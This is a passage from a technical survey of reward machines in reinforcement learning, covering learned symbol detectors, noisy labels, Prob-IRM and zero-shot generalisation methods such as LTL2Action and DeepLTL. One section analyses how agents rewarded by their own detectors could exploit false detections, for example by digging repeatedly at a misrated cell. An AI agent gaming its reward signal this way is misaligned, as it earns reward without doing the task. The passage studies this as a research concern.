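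Umili and colleagues take these low numbers as a sign that the tasks suit symbol learning. That seems too optimistic for anyone who needs the correct meanings, since if even one swap remains, the detector can learn it instead. The count is also a lower limit for any particular environment, because it assumes that the agent sees every possible sequence of symbols. On a map where some sequences never occur, more readings may fit.

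A swap does no harm while the agent keeps to the task it trained on. The machine state "has mail" then reliably means that the agent has coffee, and the policy is just as good. But if somebody reuses the symbols for a new task, such as bringing only coffee, the agent will fetch the mail, and a person who reads the machine state will misunderstand what the agent is doing.

The designer could break the symmetry by giving 0.2 for the first coffee and 0.3 for the first mail, labeling a single picture of a coffee machine, or training the detector on a second task in which only coffee counts. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) applies neural reward machines to agents that train on many temporal-logic tasks, and reports that this also reduces the problem of sparse rewards.

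### Learning the symbols and the machine together

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) also drops the assumption that the machine is known. The system represents the transition and reward tables as adjustable numbers and trains them together with the detector to predict the agent's rewards.

A finite-state machine moves to exactly one next state, but training by small adjustments requires quantities that change smoothly. Dewidar and Umili therefore assign each possible next state a probability proportional to exp(x/τ), where x is the state's score and τ is a temperature. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the first is above 0.9999, so the transition table behaves almost like an ordinary machine's.

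In the same gridworld tasks, this method generally earned more reward than recurrent networks over five runs. The advantage was largest when the task included places to avoid. Dewidar and Umili suggest this is because stepping on a forbidden place brings an immediate, unambiguous penalty, which the system can learn from quickly. They gave the system the correct number of symbols, five, and acknowledge that doing so is unrealistic in many applications.

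Rewards were similar with five machine states and with thirty, so the designer does not have to guess the number exactly. However, good rewards do not guarantee that the machine represents the task exactly, which matters to anyone who wants to read it. Visiting three places in any order takes eight states, so a policy that does well on such a task with a five-state machine must be relying on an approximation.

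#### Do the learned symbols match human concepts?

Dewidar and Umili say their method is far more explainable than a recurrent network because an automaton is small and finite. But they compare the methods by reward, and an agent can earn a high reward using symbols that mean nothing to a person.

The symbols start without names, so a person has to look at the images that the detector assigns to "symbol 3" and decide what they have in common. The numbering is also arbitrary, and all 120 ways of ordering five symbols work equally well. This is harmless if a person can name each symbol afterwards.

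A bigger problem arises if the system's categories differ from human ones. The rewards only force the system to separate things that affect the reward differently. If the task is to bring either coffee or mail to the office, the system needs only one symbol for both. If it has a spare symbol, it could also divide coffee machines into those on the left of the map and those on the right. When people know what the categories should be, they can check for this by labelling a sample of images and comparing their labels with the symbols. Unlike reward curves, a good match would support the claim that the machine is readable.

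### Testing the observation directly

Some observations need no detector, because the numbers in them already have a clear meaning. The symbolic reward machines of Krug and Neider use this. In place of a proposition such as "at the left inner office", a transition carries a formula about the observation, for example

5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6,

where x and y are the agent's coordinates. After each step the machine tests the formulas on the new observation and follows the transition whose formula is true. The formulas have to be linear, so they can compare weighted sums of the variables with constants.

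If a person writes the formulas, learning works as it does in QRM. Krug and Neider got identical results from the two methods when both used the same random seed. They had expected this, because the formulas do the same job as the labelling function. The designer still has to know where the office is, but now puts that knowledge in the machine instead of the environment's code.

The system can also find the formulas itself. It follows the same procedure as JIRP, except that the solver also has to choose the tests. Krug and Neider give the solver a template, which is a box with an unknown lower and upper limit for each variable. A formula can require the observation to be inside or outside the box. If the boxes for two transitions from the same machine state overlap, neither transition applies in the overlap, so the next state is unambiguous. If an observation satisfies no formula, the machine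 stays in its current state and the reward is 0.

Krug and Neider tested this in an office world of 15 × 11 units, where the agent had to visit two inner offices in order and return to its starting point. With whole-number coordinates, the system learned an optimal policy, and its machine gave the correct rewards on every episode that could occur. With continuous coordinates, the machine was very nearly right, and its limits for the first office were within about 0.002 of the true ones. The policies were good but not optimal, and the same was true for agents with the correct machine.

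The third task used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. In this version, the car had to reach the right-hand peak, return to the valley and almost stop, and then reach the left-hand peak. The method handled the speed condition in the same way as the position conditions. A DQN agent without a reward machine did poorly on all the continuous tasks, even though it received the last 100 observations.

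Some features of the office task made the problem easier. The target regions were boxes, so the template could describe them exactly. Each stage also had its own reward, of 1, 2 and 10, which indicated where each region was. With a reward only at the end, the agent would have had to find the first two regions by comparing successful and failed episodes, and many more boxes would have fitted the data.

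Symbolic reward machines suit observations that consist of a few numbers with fixed meanings, such as positions, speeds, joint angles or temperatures. McIlraith's rule that the bath must be between 38 and 43 degrees would fit into one formula if the agent had a thermometer. Camera images are a poor match. A colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, each with a lower and an upper limit, so a single box would have 24,576 limits to find. Even then, the box would describe the colours of particular pixels, and a coffee machine appears in different pixels whenever the camera moves.

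## What happens when the event detectors are wrong?

A wrong label also affects later steps, because the error carries forward in the machine's state. For example, if a detector falsely reports that the agent has picked up coffee, the agent heads for the office with nothing to deliver. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that have the correct reward machine but fallible detectors.

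### The gold-mining robot

Their main example is a robot on a small grid that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot in the bottom-left corner. The four cells in the rightmost column contain gold, and two cells in the second column contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The reward machine has the states u₀ ("no gold yet") and u₁ ("has gold"), and reaching the depot in u₁ earns a reward of 1. In an earlier workshop paper, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), visiting the depot also ends the episode, so a robot that arrives with pyrite has failed.

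The robot knows its position but cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. For each cell, it has an estimated probability that digging there yields gold. The estimate is 0.6 for one pyrite cell and 0.3 for the other.

Li and colleagues call this kind of problem a noisy reward machine environment. It consists of an environment without rewards, a reward machine, the true labelling function L, and an abstraction model M. The rewards depend on L, but the agent never sees the labels. Instead it has M, which uses the history of observations and actions to estimate something relevant to the task, such as the probability of each label. M could be a sensor, a classifier or a pretrained model, and its estimates can be wrong.

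The agent receives the true rewards during training, but afterwards the policy needs only the observations and the output of M. This suits a robot that trains in a simulator, where the program records what the robot digs up, and then works in a real mine.

### Why the problem becomes partially observable

Without correct labels, the agent cannot observe the machine state u. The problem's state is still the pair ⟨s, u⟩ and changes as in the product MDP, but the agent's observations depend only on s. Li and colleagues prove that the problem is therefore equivalent to a POMDP over these pairs.

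M does not appear in that POMDP. M's output depends only on the history, so an agent with unlimited memory and computing power could do without it. A better M can make learning faster, but it cannot raise the highest achievable return.

Hiding the labels doesn't lower that maximum either if the agent observes the full environment state, because the labels are a function of what it has already seen. In the gold-mining task, the gold is in the same cells in every episode, so an agent that remembered all its digs could learn from the true rewards which cells are worth digging.

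The labels can be valuable when part of the environment is hidden. Suppose a hidden switch stays in one of two positions for the whole episode, and the agent earns 1 whenever it picks the matching action. The agent earns 0.5 per step on average by guessing. If the labels show the switch's position, the agent can earn 1 on every step after the first.

### Three ways to estimate the machine state

Li and colleagues divide the agent into two modules. One estimates the machine state, and the other is a policy that takes this estimate and the history as input. They compare three versions of the first module:

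- **Naive** trusts each detection. M returns a single label, and the estimated machine state is ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, M(hₜ)), where hₜ is the history up to step t.
- **Independent belief updating (IBU)** keeps a belief over machine states and updates it much as neural reward machines do. M returns a probability M(hₜ)[σ] for each label σ, and bₜ(u) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u′) · M(hₜ)[σ], summed over all pairs for which δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.
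- **Temporal dependency modelling (TDM)** skips the labels. M predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, so bₜ = M(hₜ).

A method is consistent if an ideal M would make its belief exactly right after every history. All three methods are consistent when the agent observes the full environment state, because an ideal M could then return the true labels or, for TDM, the true machine state. Only TDM is always consistent in partially observable environments.

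Naive fails there because it always commits to one machine state, even when two are equally likely. IBU fails because it cannot move probability back to an earlier state when later evidence shows that a transition did not happen. Suppose a proposition is equally likely to be true throughout the episode or false throughout, and the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ if the proposition is true. The first observation gives no information, so the correct belief in u₁ is 0.5. The second shows that the proposition is false, so the correct belief drops to 0. But no transition leads from u₁ back to u₀, so IBU's belief in u₁ stays at 0.5 or higher, whatever M returns.

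Consistency is a weak requirement because it does not constrain how a method performs when M makes errors. TDM satisfies it almost by definition, since its ideal M returns the right answer. The gold-mining grid is fully observable, so IBU is also consistent there, but it still fails with the robot's actual ratings.

### Counting the same error several times

If the robot digs once at the pyrite cell rated 0.6, IBU sets the belief in u₁ to 0.6. A second dig at the same cell moves 60 per cent of the remaining 0.4 to u₁, which gives 0.84. After k digs the belief is 1 − 0.4ᵏ.

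| Digs at this cell | Naive | IBU | Belief the rating justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.936 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.6 |

The extra digs provide no information. Either every dig at this cell yields gold or none does, so if the rating is wrong for the first dig, it is wrong for all of them. IBU, however, treats the digs as separate chances of finding gold.

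Digging at different cells can justify a higher belief. After one dig at the cell rated 0.6 and one at the cell rated 0.3, the belief should be 1 − 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.72, if errors in the two ratings are independent.

One solution is to update the belief only on the first dig at each cell. This works on a grid, but an agent with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, and its detector may make the same mistake on many similar images.

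### How the trained agents behaved

Li and colleagues tested the methods on gold mining and three larger tasks:

- In Traffic Light, the agent drives through an intersection to collect a package and then returns home. Crossing on red brings a penalty, but only once the agent is home. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light while reversing through the intersection.
- In Kitchen, a robot has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the robot cannot check until it enters the kitchen.
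- In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar of a named colour, one of 18, and then enter a portal.

The abstraction models for these three tasks were trained on 2,000 episodes per task, with correct labels and machine states. That came to 103,000 steps for Traffic Light, 397,000 for Kitchen and 3.7 million for Colour Matching. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the models were also trained further on the agents' own episodes, to show that partial observability remains a problem even with almost unlimited data.

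Over eight runs, TDM learned about as quickly as agents with the true labels and reached similar returns in all four tasks. Agents with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. Li and colleagues show the returns only as learning curves, but they describe the behaviour that each method produced:

| Task | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs at the pyrite cell rated 0.6, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly at the same cells | digs at several different cells |
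| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | stays outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

In Kitchen, IBU makes the same mistake as in gold mining. At every step outside the kitchen, M gives each chore a 1/3 chance of being done, so after t steps the belief that it is done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps, the belief is 0.98 for each chore and about 0.95 for all three, even though the robot has not looked inside.

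Naive succeeds in Kitchen because its rounding happens to help. It treats a 1/3 chance that a chore is done as not done, so the robot goes into the kitchen to find out. The same rounding is dangerous in Traffic Light, where the light is usually red less than half the time, so an agent reversing through the intersection always concludes that it did not cross on red. The agent still receives the true penalty at home, but nothing in its estimated machine state explains the penalty, which probably makes it hard to learn from.

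In Colour Matching, the detector was least certain near the distance at which an agent starts to count as touching a pillar, and the agents could avoid this uncertainty by moving closer. On recordings of random behaviour, where no agent was compensating this way, TDM tracked the machine state more accurately than the other two methods.

TDM's model predicts the states of one particular reward machine, so a new task needs new training data with the correct machine states. Li and colleagues warn that the model could also be inaccurate if some transitions rarely occur in the data. In gold mining, TDM did not have to learn to handle correlated errors, because the researchers programmed it to update only on the first dig at a cell.

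Naive and IBU can reuse a general detector for any machine with the same propositions. In a separate test on Traffic Light recordings, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the colour of the cell the agent was in. The resulting estimates of the machine state were nearly as accurate as those from a model trained on correct labels. The researchers did not train any agents with GPT-4o's labels.

### Learning the machine itself from noisy labels

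When the reward machine must also be learned, detector errors corrupt the examples used to infer it. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns a machine from uncertain labels while training the policy. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended Prob-IRM from tables to neural networks and from gridworlds to continuous movement.

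Prob-IRM first converts each sensor reading into a probability with Bayes' rule. Suppose an office map has 108 squares, two of them with coffee, and the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time on both kinds of square. When it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is really there is

0.99 · 2 / (0.99 · 2 + 0.01 · 106) ≈ 0.65.

Over a third of the reports are false, because there are so many more squares without coffee.

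#### Examples the learner may ignore

Prob-IRM draws ten possible label traces from each recorded episode by sampling each proposition according to its probability. The episode's outcome (success, failure or no result) is certain. If a successful episode contains coffee with probability 0.9 and then the office with probability 1, about nine of the ten samples will be (coffee, office) and one will be (office).

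JIRP would have to fit every trace. Prob-IRM instead gives each distinct trace a penalty and searches for the machine that minimizes the sum of its length and the penalties for the traces it gets wrong. A trace's penalty is higher when it appears more often among the samples, and lower when many other examples share its outcome. In the coffee example, ignoring the single (office) trace adds only a small penalty, while fitting it would require a machine that counts visiting the office without coffee as success.

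A trained agent mostly repeats its successful route, so other informative traces become rare and their penalties shrink. Prob-IRM therefore adds artificial traces, generated from the current reward machine, at a quarter of the weight. This substantially sped up learning in a task where the agent had to touch four coloured balls in order.

#### When to look for a new machine

When labels are noisy, a single mismatch could be a detector error, so Prob-IRM does not reject a reward machine after just one. At the end of each episode, it computes −log p, where p is the probability that its belief over machine states assigns to the actual outcome. If the average since the last change of machine exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to p of about 0.55, it searches for a new machine. It also waits a minimum number of episodes between searches. In the 2026 version, it keeps the old machine unless the new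 one has a better score. After each change, it trains a new policy from scratch.

Prob-IRM gives the policy a belief over machine states, computed with the IBU rule, and adds shaping rewards. A machine state's potential is the total number of machine states minus the number of transitions still needed for success. A belief's potential is the average potential of the machine states under that belief.

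In the paper's machine for the coffee task, reward shaping does not reward the agent for fetching coffee. A label with both coffee and office would lead directly from u₀ to success, so u₀ and u₁ are each one transition from success and have the same potential. In a learned machine without that direct transition, shaping would reward fetching coffee. Success and failure also have different potentials, so the usual guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policies doesn't strictly apply.

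#### Results

The 2026 experiments compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives. One used a handcrafted machine and the same kind of belief as Prob-IRM, and another used ISA, the logic-based method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which assumes correct labels. The third was recurrent PPO, which received the noisy labels but no machine. In the main tests, noise affected only the sensor for the first required event or, in the task that requires both coffee and mail, the sensors for both. A detection from a noisy sensor was correct 90 or 80 per cent of the time.

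| Task | Prob-IRM compared with the handcrafted machine | ISA with noise | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | equally good, but slower to learn | much worse than without noise | never reliable |
| Deliver coffee and mail | about equally good | worse still | fails |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | reliable at 90%, worse at 80% | does not converge | fails |
| Touch red, green, blue balls in order | nearly as good | much worse than without noise | much slower |
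| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | equally good | worse than without noise | slower, but succeeds |
| Touch red, green, blue, cyan balls in order | succeeds at both levels | fails even without noise | no progress |

These noise levels are lower than they sound. With coffee on two of the 108 squares, a sensor that is right on about 99.5 per cent of steps produces detections that are correct 80 per cent of the time. On squares without coffee, it gives a false alarm about once in 213 steps. The comparison with recurrent PPO is also not entirely even, because recurrent PPO had no shaping rewards. But Prob-IRM's final performance on the coffee task was similar with and without shaping, so shaping alone does not explain the gap there.

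In another test, linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the simulated sensors. Their average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. F1 accounts for both missed events and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handcrafted machine, and both ended with suboptimal policies.

When 80 per cent of detections were correct, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. If each of five true events survives sampling with probability 0.8, only about a third of the sampled traces contain all five. In the 2024 experiments, training on the coffee task did not finish within 24 hours when all the sensors it needs were noisy and only half of the detections were correct. Parać and colleagues put the practical lower limit for correct detections at about 75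 per cent.

They also tried replacing the belief with a fixed threshold, counting any proposition with a higher probability as true. When detections had a probability of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection and made learning impossible. The lower threshold accepts every detection, as ISA does. This suggests that much of Prob-IRM's advantage over ISA in the coffee task may come from its ability to ignore bad examples rather than from the belief.

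#### Limits of Prob-IRM

Prob-IRM has the same problem with repeated errors because it uses the IBU rule. In an example from the 2026 paper, the agent keeps walking into a wall, so it stays on one square, and the sensor reports coffee each time. The agent's belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. Parac and colleagues call this overestimation, since the agent has learned nothing new.

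That is true if the sensor always makes the same error on the same square. If its errors were independent, Bayes' rule would put the probability above 0.9999 after three reports in a row. After one report followed by a reading without coffee, the probability should be about 0.02, but IBU would leave it at about 0.65. IBU gets all these cases wrong because it treats each reading as a new chance that coffee appeared, when all of them are evidence about one fact. Parac and colleagues nevertheless found that IBU's mistakes had little practical effect in their experiments.

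The learner can also switch back and forth between two incomplete machines. Suppose success means reaching either A or B, all penalties add up to 10, and each transition adds 6 to the machine's length. If half of the successful traces end at A and half at B, ignoring one half adds a penalty of 5, less than the 6 added by another transition, so the learner keeps a machine that recognises only one of the two. When the other kind of trace becomes more common, it switches. Parac and colleagues show that this could go on forever, though each switch needs more new traces than the last, and the hundredth would need about 500 million. Their experiments used a penalty total of 3,200, so the penalty for ignoring half of the successes would be far larger than the length added by a transition.

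Searching for machines can also take a lot of time. In the task of visiting A, B, C and D with detections at 80 per cent, the search took 27 per cent of total training time on average and up to 75 per cent.

### Correcting the labels instead

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, by Verginis and colleagues, addresses the same problem by improving the labels. According to Parac and colleagues, the method uses a threshold to turn its uncertain labels into definite ones, then infers a machine as JIRP does. Each visit to a state updates the estimate of which propositions are true there. The method keeps both the labelling function used for its current examples and the best estimate so far, and restarts the inference when the two differ too much.

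Returning to the same square helps because the method treats repeated readings as evidence about one fact. But the method assumes that a state always has the same label. If the coffee machine moves between episodes, the old evidence is misleading. The method also has to recognise when the agent has returned to a state, which is difficult when positions are continuous. Parac and colleagues suggest that Prob-IRM could be combined with this kind of label learning.

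### Agents paid by their own detectors

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a false detection can mislead the agent but never earns it reward, because the rewards come from the true labels. They leave training without true rewards to future work. Agents trained with Ground-Compose-Reinforce or Prob-IRM compute their own rewards from the events they detect, so a false detection can also earn them reward.

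At each step, a Prob-IRM agent's reward is the increase in its belief that it has succeeded minus the increase in its belief that it has failed. Apart from shaping, discounting and a tiny starting value, its total reward for the episode is therefore its final belief in success minus its final belief in failure, and actual success affects that total only by changing these beliefs.

The gold-mining robot shows how an agent could benefit from this. If Naive computed the reward, the robot could dig at the pyrite cell rated 0.6 and collect 1 at the depot, without making the longer trip to the real gold. If IBU computed it, the reward would equal the belief in u₁, which the robot could raise by digging again. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring travel, k digs are worth 0.99ᵏ · (1 − 0.4ᵏ), which is 0.59 for one dig and peaks at 0.94 for five. The true reward is 0 in every case. Updating only on the first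 dig would remove the reason to dig again, but the robot could still gain by choosing cells that are rated too high.

Something similar happened in the DrawerWorld experiment, where the agent trained on predicted rewards satisfied its reward model but not the correct labels. But that model predicted rewards for whole tasks rather than detecting single events. In the robot scenes, the poor results of *RM-VLM* agents that trusted faulty labels show how much wrong labels hurt performance, but not whether the agents had learned to seek out false detections.

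Parac and colleagues found a related effect when they made the coffee, office and decoration sensors all noisy. Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine, which could move directly from u₀ to success if coffee and office were detected together. The small probability of this at each step added up until the belief in success was high enough to end the episode early. That belief grew more slowly in the machines Prob-IRM learned. Parac and colleagues don't report whether any agent learned to cause these false endings, nor do they specify whether the returns in their graphs count real successes or the agent's beliefs. Recording both real successes and the agent's beliefs during training would show whether agents were gaining reward from false detections.

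Prob-IRM has a partial safeguard because it compares its belief with the actual outcome after each episode. An episode ends early only when the combined belief in success and failure reaches 0.5. If the task is actually unfinished, the belief p in that outcome is at most 0.5, so −log p is at least 0.69, above the threshold of 0.6. An agent that kept ending episodes this way would trigger a search for a new machine. But the search would not fix the faulty detector, and the safeguard works only if Prob-IRM has correct information about whether the task is finished.

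## Can one agent carry out tasks it was never trained on?

CRM and HRM train an agent for a particular set of tasks. Suppose an agent has learned to bring coffee to the office and then receives a reward machine for bringing mail to square A. State u₁ means "has coffee" in the first machine and "has mail" in the second, so a policy π(a | s, u) trained on the first sends the agent to the office in u₁ when it should go to A. If the new machine has more states, the policy receives inputs that did not occur in training.

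Toro Icarte and colleagues pointed out this gap when they compared CRM with hindsight experience replay. Ground-Compose-Reinforce has the same gap because, although it reuses its event detectors, it trains a new policy for each reward machine.

Carrying out a new task without further training is called zero-shot generalisation. It requires giving the policy an input that means the same thing in every task. Researchers have tried an encoding of the whole remaining task, a library of reusable skills, and a list of events to reach and avoid.

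### Giving the policy the remaining formula

In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) replace the machine state with the formula that the agent still has to satisfy. After each step, a program rewrites the formula using the current label, as in the translation of the coffee task. The agent earns 1 if the formula becomes "true" and −1 if it becomes "false", and either result ends the episode.

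Once the agent has the coffee, the remaining part of the coffee task is ¬d U (o ∧ ¬d). The matching mail task has the same formula remaining once the agent has the mail. The policy π(a | s, φ) chooses actions based on the state and the remaining formula, so if it has learned the last stage of one task, it can also do the last stage of the other.

A graph neural network encodes the formula as a tree, with operators at the branches and propositions at the leaves, and gives each node a vector. In each of eight rounds, it updates every node's vector from those of the nodes below it. The policy then receives the root's vector together with the observation. Vaezipoor and colleagues also made later learning faster by pretraining this network in a toy environment with no map, where each action makes one proposition true.

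For every formula in the training set, the best policy of the form π(a | s, φ) provably earns as much reward as the best policy that remembers the whole history. The proof follows the same reasoning as for the product MDP. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find this policy, and it doesn't cover formulas outside the training set.

#### Longer and wider tasks

The main tests used LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters that each appear twice in random places. Every training episode had a new random task. In the avoidance tasks, the agent had to visit letters in order and avoid a particular letter at each stage. Training tasks had one or two such sequences, with up to three stages each. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs, which is the share of tasks completed minus the share violated:

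| Agent | Tasks like those in training | One sequence of six stages | Three sequences of two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten formula, pretrained graph network | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Rewritten formula, recurrent network | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Original formula, recurrent network | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Only which propositions help or harm now | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The graph network performed well on longer sequences. It scored 0.99, higher than on the training tasks, probably because the longer tasks had only one sequence to follow. Tasks with three parallel sequences were much harder. The agent's average reward of 0.64 on these means that it completed 64 per cent of them if all the other episodes ran out of time, and up to 82 per cent if some or all of the others ended in violations.

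In a second set of tasks, with nothing to avoid, the agent trained on up to four sequences of up to five stages. It still completed 98 per cent of tasks with 15 stages and 99 per cent of tasks with 12 sequences. But the agent in the last row of the table completed 94 and 99 per cent respectively, so these results provide little evidence about the benefit of encoding the whole formula.

LTL2Action cannot learn tasks such as "keep returning to A forever", because the formula never becomes true or false, so the agent never receives a reward.

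### Encoding the automaton

Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, specify each task with a finite automaton instead of a formula. A graph network learns to turn automata into vectors, called embeddings, by training on randomly generated automata built from reach-and-avoid tasks. The network then stays fixed while the policy learns to act on the embeddings. At test time, the network encodes the new automaton and the policy acts on its embedding.

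An embedding is harmful if it gives two different tasks the same vector, because the policy then has to treat them alike. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for learning provably correct embeddings and claims that they allow optimal policies for many tasks. It also gives a PAC guarantee for learning policies conditioned on finite automata.

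Jackermeier and Abate (2024) compared their method, DeepLTL, with the 2024 embeddings in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot drives between coloured zones. On six hand-written tasks whose automata had four to eight states, the embeddings gave success rates of 87 to 99 per cent, about the same as DeepLTL. On two tasks with 15 and 19 states, they gave 65 and 66 per cent, compared with 92 and 94 for DeepLTL. The results for the larger automata varied a lot between the five runs, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points.

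An agent using the embeddings also handled a task that LTL cannot express, in which it had to visit some zones an even number of times. It succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes. DeepLTL, which can also start from an automaton, succeeded in 96 per cent.

### Reusing skills

An agent could instead learn skills such as "get the mail" once and combine them for each new task. *LTL-Transfer* (2022) trains on a set of tasks and keeps the sub-policies. Each has two conditions attached, one that it maintains while it runs and one that it makes true at the end. For a new formula, the algorithm:

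1. builds a reward machine and prunes it;
2. finds the paths from the current machine state to success;
3. collects the stored sub-policies whose conditions match the first transition of any path;
4. runs the one with the highest score in the current environment state.

If the machine state has not changed afterwards, the algorithm tries the next sub-policy. When none is left, it reports failure.

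*Skill Machines* can also build skills that the agent never practised. The agent learns a Q-function for each basic skill, and the method combines these Q-functions according to a logical expression. For example, it can combine skills for "red" and "circle" into one for "red and not a circle". Each state of the machine selects a combination. The paper claims that the agent can then solve multi-stage tasks with little or no further learning.

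#### A plan that locks the agent in

Skills learned separately can fail when combined. Take the task of bringing both coffee and mail to the office, collected in either order. The coffee machine and the office are in a room whose doors all lock once the agent steps inside, and the mail is outside. A planner has learned these distances from practice with the doors open:

| Route through the machine | Estimated steps | Predicted return (γ = 0.9) | Actual return |
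|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, mail, office | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | 0.39 | 0 |
| mail, coffee, office | 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The planner chooses the first route. The agent fetches the coffee, the doors lock, and it can never reach the mail. Every skill works as trained, but whether the agent can get the mail, and how quickly, depends on where the previous skill left it, and the machine state "has coffee" doesn't record that. Trying another sub-policy, as LTL-Transfer does, doesn't help because the agent has already changed the machine state and cannot leave the room. HRM has a milder form of this problem when it goes to the nearest coffee machine regardless of where the office is.

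Vaezipoor and colleagues used two such rooms to demonstrate the problem, one with a blue and a red square and the other with a blue and a green square. The task was either to visit blue and then red, or to visit blue and then green. An agent told only to go to blue next chose the wrong room half the time, while LTL2Action learned to choose correctly.

Jackermeier and Abate also designed a test for planners. The robot had to avoid blue until it reached green or yellow, and had to visit magenta. Yellow was the safer choice in this layout. GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method by Qiu, Mao and Zhu, learns a policy for each proposition and plans with a graph search over the automaton, but the search does not account for what the robot has to avoid on the way. GCRL-LTL chose green and completed the task in 9.2 per cent of episodes. LTL2Action completed it in 50.2 per cent and DeepLTL in 79.6 per cent.

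One fix is to train each skill to account for later subgoals. In *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022), the sub-policy for the current subgoal also receives the list of later ones. Training starts with single subgoals and moves to longer lists once the agent succeeds often enough. The method chooses each training list from a random batch, taking the one for which the agent's estimate of its own performance is lowest. According to Jackermeier and Abate, the method doesn't support formulas joined by "and" or tasks that never end.

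### Sequences of events to reach and avoid

In DeepLTL, a program handles the logic and gives the policy one possible way of completing the task, as a sequence of pairs. Each pair has a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid. For the coffee task, the first pair is to reach coffee while avoiding decorations, and the second is to reach the office while avoiding decorations.

The agent trains on sequences rather than formulas. Each episode gives it a random sequence, and it earns 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for producing a label it should avoid. Training begins with short sequences. The agent learns a policy π(a | s, σ) and a value function V(s, σ), where σ is the sequence. A recurrent network reads σ from back to front, so that the next subgoal has the most influence.

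At test time, a program translates the new formula into a Büchi automaton and searches it for every path that leads to success. For a task that never ends, success means reaching a loop through an accepting state. Each path gives one sequence, and the agent follows the sequence with the highest value. It chooses again when the machine state changes.

In the locked-room example, V should be close to 0 for "coffee, mail, office" and about 0.25 for "mail, coffee, office", so the agent would get the mail first. This works only if the agent has practised in rooms whose doors lock.

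#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee in *DeepLTL* is for a scheme that discounts visits to accepting states but not the steps between them. The best policy under this scheme satisfies a random task with a probability that falls short of the maximum by at most

2 · log(1/γ) · O,

where O is the largest average number of visits to accepting states, under any policy, on runs that fail. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the shortfall is at most 0.10. For "eventually deliver coffee", no failed run ever visits an accepting state, so O is 0 and the policy is optimal.

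The experiments used ordinary discounting instead, to encourage the agent to finish quickly, so the guarantee doesn't cover the trained agents. Jackermeier and Abate give an example where ordinary discounting changes which action is best. One action always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. With the other, there is a 99 per cent chance that the agent visits an accepting state on every step and a 1 per cent chance that it fails permanently. With ordinary discounting and γ = 0.9, the first is worth 5.3 and the second 9.9, so the agent takes the 1 per cent risk in order to collect rewards more often.

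#### Tasks longer than those in training

DeepLTL trained on sequences of up to three subgoals in LetterWorld. These were the success rates on longer tasks, over five runs:

| Method | 12 letters in order | Six letters in order, each with another to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| DeepLTL | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The table gives LTL2Action 0.13, while Vaezipoor and colleagues reported 0.99 for it on six-stage avoidance tasks in the same environment. They trained it for 20 million steps on avoidance tasks with up to three stages. Jackermeier and Abate trained it for 15 million steps on avoidance tasks with only two stages, mixed with tasks that had nothing to avoid. How far a method generalises seems to depend heavily on its training tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding.

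DeepLTL can do well on tasks with large automata. It succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes on a task whose automaton had 656 states, but in 82 per cent on a task that only required avoiding five letters until reaching a sixth, and then a seventh. The first task can be completed in many ways, and the agent only has to find one it can follow. Some formulas still have automata that are too large to build. LTL2Action does not need to build one, since it only rewrites the formula after each label.

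### One subgoal at a time, or several?

DeepLTL can receive a longer sequence than any in its training. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık et al., 2025) removes this problem by giving the policy only the next subgoal and what to avoid on the way. Its method, GenZ-LTL, treats avoidance as a hard constraint instead of a penalty that the agent can trade against speed. It also simplifies the agent's observations. In ZoneEnv, the robot normally has a separate distance reading for each colour. GenZ-LTL gives the policy one reading for the colour to reach and one merged reading for all the colours to avoid.

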